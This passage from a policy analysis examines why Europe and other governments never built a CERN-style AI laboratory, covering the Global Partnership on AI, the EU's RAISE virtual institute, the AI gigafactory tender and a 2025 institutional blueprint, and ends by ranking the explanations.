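No government formally proposed a treaty for any of these laboratories. That alone does little to explain why none was built, so it is more useful to look at where the process stopped.

CERN went from a public speech to American backing at UNESCO, then to a group of official planners, a provisional body and a convention in less than five years. The AI proposals had speeches and some detailed plans behind them, but nobody had an official mandate to turn the plans into an agreement, as Pierre Auger had done for CERN from inside UNESCO. The nearest equivalents for AI were NITI Aayog, which could not secure control of AI policy even in India, and the government of Baden-Württemberg, a German state that could not found an intergovernmental organisation alone.

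The cost of planning was not the obstacle. CERN's provisional body asked for at most $250,000, or about $3 million in today's money. The Commission gave each of its first AI networks up to four times as much, but it paid them to do joint research and train students, not to draft a convention.

The lack of a sponsor matters more than the lack of a treaty, because governments can use other legal forms. EuroHPC is based on an EU regulation, and the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) doesn't need a new treaty either.

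### The Global Partnership on AI

The French and Canadian leaders, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, sponsored an international AI body in this period, but it wasn't a laboratory. The panel they backed became the Global Partnership on AI, which started work in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as founding members. The United States had held back until that May, when Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI.

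The partnership's experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them. Canada and Quebec promised the Montreal centre up to 15 million Canadian dollars over five years, about half as much per year as the Commission spent on a single network of excellence. In 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI.

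Governments are unlikely to have chosen the forum as a cheaper substitute for the laboratory. The forum's funding could not have built even one ELLIS lab, and the two do different jobs. The governments that founded CERN in 1954 helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency three years later, and they did not close CERN as a result.

The partnership may have drawn attention away from a laboratory, though. Macron and Trudeau could have used their political capital on a laboratory instead, and afterwards any minister who wanted to show international cooperation on AI could point to the partnership. This probably mattered most for worldwide proposals such as Fischer and Wenger's, because the partnership took on part of their hub's work on norms. There is no good evidence that it affected the European plans.

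### The EU's second attempt

On 18 July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The promise appears in *Political Guidelines*, her programme for a second term as president of the European Commission, in a chapter on productivity and spreading digital technology. She gave no budget, site or legal form for the council. On the same page she made a much more specific promise, to give start-ups and industry access to new supercomputing capacity within 100 days.

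Her scientific advisers had already recommended a distributed institute for AI in science instead of a single central organisation, according to European Interest. When she announced her plan, their chair, Nicole Grobert, welcomed it as a sign that the proposal was "gaining traction". So people close to the Commission understood from the start that the new CERN would have no central laboratory.

The result was the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE. EURAXESS, the EU's website for researchers, describes it as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'" (*€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27*, 2025). The Commission launched a pilot at a summit in Copenhagen in November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025). The pilot has €107 million (era.gv.at, *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute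 to drive AI breakthroughs in science*, 2025), about a twelfth of what CERN's members contribute in one year.

The funding again goes to groups of institutions. One call, *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, funds a network of laboratories that use AI to study materials. For research on AI itself, CORDIS's *Apply AI* is for a consortium of leading institutes that already have their own buildings and research teams.

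In June 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase, and the Commission was looking for scientists to join an advisory board, according to era.gv.at's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). RAISE gained a hub that October. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes it as a gateway where researchers can find information, computing power and other researchers, whereas the hub CLAIRE proposed would have had room for 800 of them. In the same week the Commission began to collect pledges of models, computing time and other help from outside organisations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) names Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first contributors, so the network gets some of its tools from AI companies, although Marcus had wanted a laboratory that would be an alternative to corporate AI.

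The Centre for Future Generations has argued that RAISE could still become the research hub of a real CERN for AI if the Commission designs it properly. That would require permanent staff and much more money.

The EU has far larger plans for computers. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI, which it wants in operation by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts the hoped-for public money at more than €10 billion and the private money at another €20 billion. If the governments find their share, the public money will be almost a hundred times the budget of the RAISE pilot. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that the governments had committed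 only about €1 billion, and that the chips would still be American.

The gigafactories are mainly industrial projects rather than pooled laboratories. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out, with an investment of at least €4 billion to €5 billion at each site. Governments can support a site by buying time on its computers. Portugal has set aside up to €200 million for computing time at a proposed site in Sines, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). A government that takes part as a buyer is a large customer with no vote on a shared research agenda.

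In October the EU moved the deadline for gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is only weak evidence of failure, since bidders for big contracts often wait until the last few days. An informal call a year earlier had drawn 76 responses covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries. The EU then raised the number of gigafactories it would support to seven. Adding sites was easier than picking a single winner because so many governments hoped for one.

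### What a complete design had to settle

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, January 2025) shows most clearly what the early proposals left open. It followed CFG's first report with a full institutional plan. The team spent five months on the plan after officials and companies kept asking them the same questions.

| Question | The 2025 blueprint | Earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
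| What is it for? | A science of trustworthy general-purpose AI, with at least 25% of resources for fundamental research | CLAIRE covered "all of AI" |
| Who controls it? | A board of member governments, with votes partly weighted by contribution | Marcus and NITI Aayog gave no voting rules |
| Who can join, and who can be removed? | EU and associated states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada; members can suspend or expel each other | Stanford's outline for MAIRI had no procedure for removal |
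| How does it handle dangerous work? | Secure in-house teams, separate from open projects | ELLIS and CLAIRE did not plan for secret research |
| What does it cost? | €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years | Most gave no figure; CLAIRE wanted about €1 billion a year |
| What is its legal form? | An EU joint undertaking, like EuroHPC | CLAIRE left this open; ELLIS wanted a treaty |

Petropoulos and colleagues also proposed running programmes by a method taken from DARPA. A programme director would get three months to refine an idea with a panel of outside experts. If the idea passed, the director could hire people and award grants with little interference for five to seven years. The group thought the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals.

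Most programmes would take place at partner institutions around Europe. Those that might help attackers, such as research on AI for cybersecurity, would go to permanent teams at a central site. This arrangement addresses two old objections by giving more countries some of the work and keeping the sensitive part away from visitors.

The laboratory would restrict access to its models more tightly as they became more dangerous. At first it would let anyone download them. It would license riskier models only to vetted companies and keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers, where customers could use them without getting a copy. The early European plans had no similar rules, because in 2018 hardly anyone expected a university project to produce a model that someone would want to steal.

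About €25 billion of the budget would go on data centres, more than three times what CERN says the LHC cost. In 2018 the ELLIS researchers had presented people as the scarce resource, but seven years later at least 70% of the proposed spending was for machines, and the members would have to replace many of the chips within a few years. Petropoulos and colleagues also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the best-funded player won't necessarily win, which is slightly at odds with this budget.

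The blueprint rejects a treaty because it would take too long. A legal comparison commissioned for the blueprint favoured a joint undertaking, and the blueprint notes that EuroHPC started ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC depended on the Commission's administration until September 2020, and the EU's auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023 because it struggled to recruit specialists. A laboratory competing with Google for researchers would need to avoid the same problem, so the blueprint calls for freedom over pay and hiring.

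The early proposals were hard to adopt because they were vague, and a minister cannot put forward a plan that has no members, budget or legal form. Better planning would have helped but would not have been enough, since the EU had a detailed plan by early 2025 and still chose a virtual institute and a set of industrial data centres.

### Which explanations survive

One way to rank the explanations is to ask, for each obstacle, whether removing it in 2019 would have made a European laboratory likely.

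1. Governments' preference for spending at home comes first. If they had been willing to put even a third of their new AI budgets into a common institution, the other problems would have been manageable. The same preference appears in the French and German programmes of 2018, the pandemic recovery plans and the competition for gigafactories, so it outlasted a large change in the technology. The quarrel over a site was only one part of it, and mostly a hypothetical one.
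2. The availability of grants for networks comes second. It gave the Commission something quick to do that offended nobody, and RAISE repeated the choice after von der Leyen had explicitly promised something like CERN. It ranks lower because the grants would have been a poor substitute if governments had really wanted a laboratory.
3. The missing instrument is third. It accounts well for the lack of urgency before 2020, and both the renewed interest in 2023 and the emphasis on computing in EFAI suggest that it mattered. But most of the public money that Europe now plans to spend on the instrument will buy computing time, not a laboratory.
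4. The lack of a sponsor is fourth. An energetic minister or official might have got a small provisional body started in 2019. Von der Leyen was a far more powerful sponsor than anyone the early proposals had, though, and two years after her promise RAISE was still a pilot.
5. Corporate dominance is fifth, because it was weakest when governments made their first decisions. It matters more for any laboratory that starts now.
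6. Dual-use controls and rivalry with China come last for a European laboratory, which could have published most of its work and did not need Chinese members.

The main obstacle to a worldwide laboratory was instead rivalry between the United States and China, because neither government would have given the other equal access to its best AI research, whatever the site or legal form. MAIRI's failure is harder to explain. It had the official backing of a commission that Congress had created, it excluded China, and its proposed funding was only about $12 million a year. Congress could easily have afforded that, so the most likely explanation is that too few of its members saw why American researchers needed a shared institute when the leading AI companies were already American.
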